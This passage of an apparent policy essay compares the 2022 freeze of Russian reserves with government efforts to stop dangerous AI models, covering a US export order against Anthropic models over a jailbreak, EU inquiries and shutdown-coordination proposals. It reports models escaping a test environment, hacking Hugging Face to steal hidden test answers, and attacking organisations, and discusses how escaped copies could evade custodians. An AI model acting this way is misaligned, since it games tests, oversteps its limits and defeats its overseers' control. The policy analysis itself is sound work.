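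The letter stretched both. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also counted the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led the industry to believe that remote use of software was not an export. And it relied on a rule about spies in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

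In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still thought the legal framework was "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could arguably include some of what a model writes, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But he doubted that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote use under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

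The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated it. In his account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

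Outsiders could not settle this, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. Many people suspected the administration of holding a grudge, because it had been quarrelling with the company for months over military uses of its models and reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

None of the published accounts mentions consultation with allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The European Commission had confirmed on 1 June that it was discussing access to Mythos for EU bodies, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026). The order treated Britons and EU citizens the same as Russians. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he had "no words" for a policy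 that banned Britain from using America's best models while favouring chip exports to China.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

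The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that the company had added more safeguards by then. This fits Anthropic's account about as well as the government's, in which the danger was real and Anthropic fixed it, because a company that wants its product back will add safeguards whether or not it thinks they are needed.

The order was faster than the freeze mainly because it needed nobody else's agreement. It was also easier to carry out. Anthropic had both models on servers it controlled and obeyed the order despite thinking it was wrong, so officials did not have to find anything or chase anyone.

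### The Commission and the escaped agents

A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents closer to a real escape. OpenAI said in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and had then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, the models did this to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic said a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

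The European Commission had just the law for this, or so it seemed. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risks", and the Commission counts loss of control among them, Fortune (2026) reported. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August. Its response went as follows:

- On 31 July officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
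- On 1 September the Commission said that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).
- By 14 October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays this from Euronews.
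- In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations might open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

More than four months after the first disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. The comparison with June is unfair to the Commission in one way, because it was asking about incidents that the companies had already reported, and nobody has suggested that it needed to stop a system that was still out of control. The Commission should also be careful with an investigation that can end in a fine of 3% of yearly sales.

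The legal dispute is more worrying than the delay. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest during testing, when a developer knows least about what its new model will do.

### Warning and blame

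Officials had months of warning before the freeze and used them to prepare. A fast AI threat might come with no warning of which system will cause trouble or when. The people most likely to see it coming work for the developer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

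But governments have had a general warning about AI, and a general warning helped a great deal in 2022. Most of the officials who prepared sanctions that winter were getting to know one another and learning which laws they could use, rather than preparing the freeze itself. The incidents of July 2026 give officials as good a reason to start the same work for AI as the troop movements gave them in 2021.

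The coalition agreed on who had attacked Ukraine. With an AI system, officials might have to establish who was behind the damage and how bad it was. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, at first assumed from the sophistication of the attack that it came from a leading AI lab. He was right, but this was a guess until OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, or had not noticed that its model was gone, investigators could have spent days suspecting a foreign intelligence service.

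The June order shows the other difficulty, which is agreeing on whether there is a threat. The government and Anthropic knew which model was involved and had both looked at the jailbreak, but they disagreed completely about whether it mattered. An invasion doesn't produce this kind of disagreement. Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of a failed response is COVID-19, where governments fought over the origin of the virus and over which experts to believe. Of all the conditions behind the freeze, an undisputed culprit looks the least likely to recur, unless the AI system does something so destructive that governments stop arguing, and by then it may have spread.

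### Custodians and copies

The best argument for treating the freeze as a precedent is that AI models, like Russia's reserves, are held by companies that governments can give orders to. When a customer uses a model like Fable over the internet, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. A government that can give orders to the developer or the servers' owner can stop the model, just as Belgium and the EU could freeze the Bank of Russia's account through Euroclear.

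There are few such companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite research by Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, finding that most of the world's AI supercomputers are in the United States and most of the rest are in China. The leading Western developers are American. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to print their finest circuits. All of these places except China belonged to the 2022 coalition or worked closely with it.

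Cutting off the supply of new chips would slow a threat that grew over many months, but a system that spread within days would use chips already installed. To respond to such a system, governments would need the help of data centre owners.

The best argument against the precedent is that an AI model can leave its custodian. A bond at Euroclear exists only as an entry in a ledger, so the Bank of Russia could not have kept a copy elsewhere. A model's weights are a file, and Rozenshtein notes that anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy. The copy runs equally well on stolen or rented machines. In February 2022 Euroclear's staff had to look for one client, under its own name and those of a few agents. A cloud company looking for an escaped model would have to find one customer's program among millions, and the account might use a false name and a stolen credit card.

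However, the copies would need "enough computing power", and for the most capable models that means racks of expensive specialised chips. Those copies could not hide on ordinary laptops, and somebody who pays for the chips might notice a stranger using them. Governments would then have perhaps hundreds of companies to instruct. That is far more than in 2022, but the task isn't hopeless, at least for large models and if most of the companies are in countries that take part.

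The custodian condition holds well before an escape but badly afterwards. The June order and most of what governments have practised concern the period before an escape. An order is therefore much more useful in the first hours, when officials will have the least evidence to justify it.

### Law and cost

In 2022 each government amended an existing law. The United States has shown that it can do something similar with AI by applying its export rules well beyond their earlier use. Its order worked for 18 days on a company that chose to comply. Another company could have asked a judge to suspend the order, and the weaknesses that Mayer Brown lists would have given it a decent chance of success. Export law is also an odd tool for the purpose because it can stop a developer from serving foreigners, but the model may keep running for Americans if the developer can tell its customers apart.

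The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That is closer to what an emergency would need, but the exemption for research leaves the scope of this power open to dispute. Withdrawing a model from the market also does not switch off copies elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese guidelines issued that September set out how providers of generative AI should prepare for, monitor, handle and learn from incidents at four levels of severity.

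Governments could therefore start from existing law, as they did in 2022. But most of this law is untested, unlike the law they used then, and courts have had little chance to rule on what it allows.

Freezing one model for a few days would do governments little harm. In June, most of the harm fell on Anthropic and on customers, who could switch to its older models or to a competitor's. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn wrote that the order might put investors off.

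A government would hesitate to shut down whole data centres on disputed evidence, because its hospitals, banks and government offices run on the same cloud companies that rent out AI chips. It would ask for exceptions, as the coalition did with SWIFT. The 2022 exceptions let Russia keep earning foreign currency, which weakened the sanctions but did not undo them. Exempting a data centre might undo the whole operation if it contained even one working copy of a spreading AI system.

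The losses would also fall very unevenly. Most of the machines are in the United States, so Washington would be in a position similar to that of Belgium, which would not let the EU lend out the money at Euroclear without guarantees. American officials might ask why their companies should lose billions while their allies lose access to a few services.

### No weekend, but a way back

The leaders announced the freeze on a Saturday night, when the main payment systems were closed, which gave them until Monday to write the law. Computing has no such pause. Anthropic's letter arrived on a Friday evening, but the timing made no difference to the models, which people use at all hours.

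Governments could try to agree in advance on a short pause, perhaps 48 or 72 hours, during which data-centre operators would not start large new AI jobs, or would isolate the machines under suspicion. The pause would end automatically unless governments renewed it. Like the weekend in 2022, it would limit what could happen while officials were still arguing. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

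Nobody has tried a hold on this scale, and operators could not always tell which jobs were dangerous. A hold would not stop jobs already running unless it covered them too, and it would not stop a system running on machines outside the participating countries.

Stopping an AI model, however, is almost as reversible as freezing reserves. Lutnick's letter of 30 June restored Anthropic's customers' access to its models, much as a government can release frozen reserves. A company can stop a model, keep the weights, and start it again if the alarm turns out to be false. That makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence than governments would want before destroying anything. A false alarm can still cause losses that cannot be undone, such as a hospital's three days without computers. The threat itself may also be irreversible, because no agreement can recall a model's weights once thieves have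 published them.

### A target at home and a rival outside

The 2022 coalition acted against an outsider. The Bank of Russia had no vote in the European Union, no allies in Congress and few customers in coalition countries who would object. The companies that own the most capable AI systems are based in coalition countries and have hundreds of millions of users, good lawyers and a great deal of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic are also important to American plans for staying ahead of China.

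In June 2026 Washington showed that it will act against one of its own companies, but the episode also showed why allies might hesitate to follow. If the Commerce Department had asked Britain and the EU to issue matching orders that Friday, their officials would have had to decide within hours whether they were dealing with a dangerous model or another round of a political feud. They might have refused, with good reason. In 2022 the allies had American intelligence that had turned out to be right. To act together against an AI threat, they would need comparable evidence, such as test results from an institute independent of both sides of the feud.

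China's role is the largest difference between the two cases. The coalition could do without China in 2022, because only about 13% of Russia's reserves were in renminbi and the coalition was content to freeze half. China would be harder to leave out of a response to a spreading AI system, because it hosts the second-largest number of AI supercomputers. If the system came from China or reached machines there, orders from Washington or Brussels would not bind the owners of those machines.

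*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most hopeful about joint action. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans. The essay compares the participating states to military coalitions of former enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union in 1941, and argues that rivals cooperate when a threat is bad enough. It admits that critics could object that the AI threat is not clear, not external, or not something an alliance can defeat.

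Rivals have cooperated before, but not always quickly. Churchill promised the Soviet Union help on the day Germany invaded, but the two governments took another twenty days to sign a short agreement. They also had an obvious common enemy. Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about today's rivals because they think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, and the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty.

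Joint action, however, may not need a treaty. In 2022 each government imposed its own ban under its own law, and the bans only had to cover the same target at about the same time. Chinese and American officials could likewise shut down machines in their own countries under their own emergency rules. Neither side would have to inspect the other's data centres, but each would have to believe the other's warning. A request from either government that the other switch off some of its best computers would look very much like a trick to slow down a competitor.

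Wilkinson and colleagues name four conditions behind the successful response to the 2008 financial crisis: harm that fell on all the major powers alike, institutions that already existed, clarity about what was happening, and authority held by a few people. The freeze met the last three conditions but not the first, because the war was doing far more harm to Ukraine than to the countries that froze the money. Those countries may have acted anyway because the freeze would do them little harm. A fast AI threat could endanger everyone while the other three conditions are mostly missing.

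### Agreed triggers and shared protocols

Several proposals would have governments do the slow parts of a response before an emergency begins. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that start automatically when specified conditions are met, under court supervision. They also recommend draft agreements that are ready to adopt, private channels between officials, and teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes. They consider these measures second best to a proper global agreement, which they think is out of reach for now. As an example of a text prepared in advance, they cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer that the United States had drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016.

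*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies cover disaster prevention at length but include very little on what everybody should do when it fails. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. No existing policy specifies who should respond to that, or how. In a crisis, officials and companies would be discussing the important questions for the first time.

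The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan for every scenario. It says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and contradictions.
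4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha thinks that a first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, and that one country or a pair such as the United States and Britain could start it.

Officials had matched the export controls item by item before the war, and the controls were ready when it began. The White House's playbook was in effect a set of if-then plans, though other governments could not read all of it. A coalition facing a fast AI threat will have similar dull work to do, such as agreeing on how a data centre in Ohio and one in Frankfurt can recognise the same model, and it can do that work now.

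But the allies had not prepared the freeze itself together, and it still passed in four days. Washington kept the plan to itself so that Russia would not move the money, though this weakened deterrence somewhat. Similar secrecy may be necessary with AI. A published list of which data centres will shut down first, and after what signal, would help a thief, and a capable AI system might also find and use it. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the filed plans. But the registry depends on many companies knowing each other's plans, and each additional reader could leak them.

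Automatic triggers are harder to judge. They would save the time that leaders spent persuading one another in February 2022, which was 67 of the 95 hours. They would also let governments argue about evidence at a calmer time. But governments could choose the wrong trigger. If they had agreed to suspend any model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, they would have had to suspend almost all of them, because, as Anthropic pointed out in June, no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If they wait for proof that a system is copying itself across borders, they may act several doublings too late.

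The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic and other companies promised might help with the first problem, but it would not help with escapes. For those, officials would need to measure how far a system had got and how fast it was growing. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the danger threshold was. A trigger that everyone can recognise may therefore be useful even if it is set slightly too high or too low.

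A trigger also gives a developer a reason to understate an escape, since admitting to one would immediately take its model offline for weeks. In 2022 the coalition did not depend on the Bank of Russia to announce that the war had begun. Plans for AI would need a source of information other than the developer, such as monitoring by cloud companies or access for government testers, and they should probably penalize failure to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

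Mengesha concedes that companies could file impressive plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out, and that officials might trust those plans too much. Regular exercises are the obvious way to check. In 2022, the first real test of whether custodians would stop a central bank's orders was the freeze itself, with about $300 billion at stake. Governments could use a harmless model to test, before an emergency, whether a cloud company can locate and isolate a particular model within an hour.
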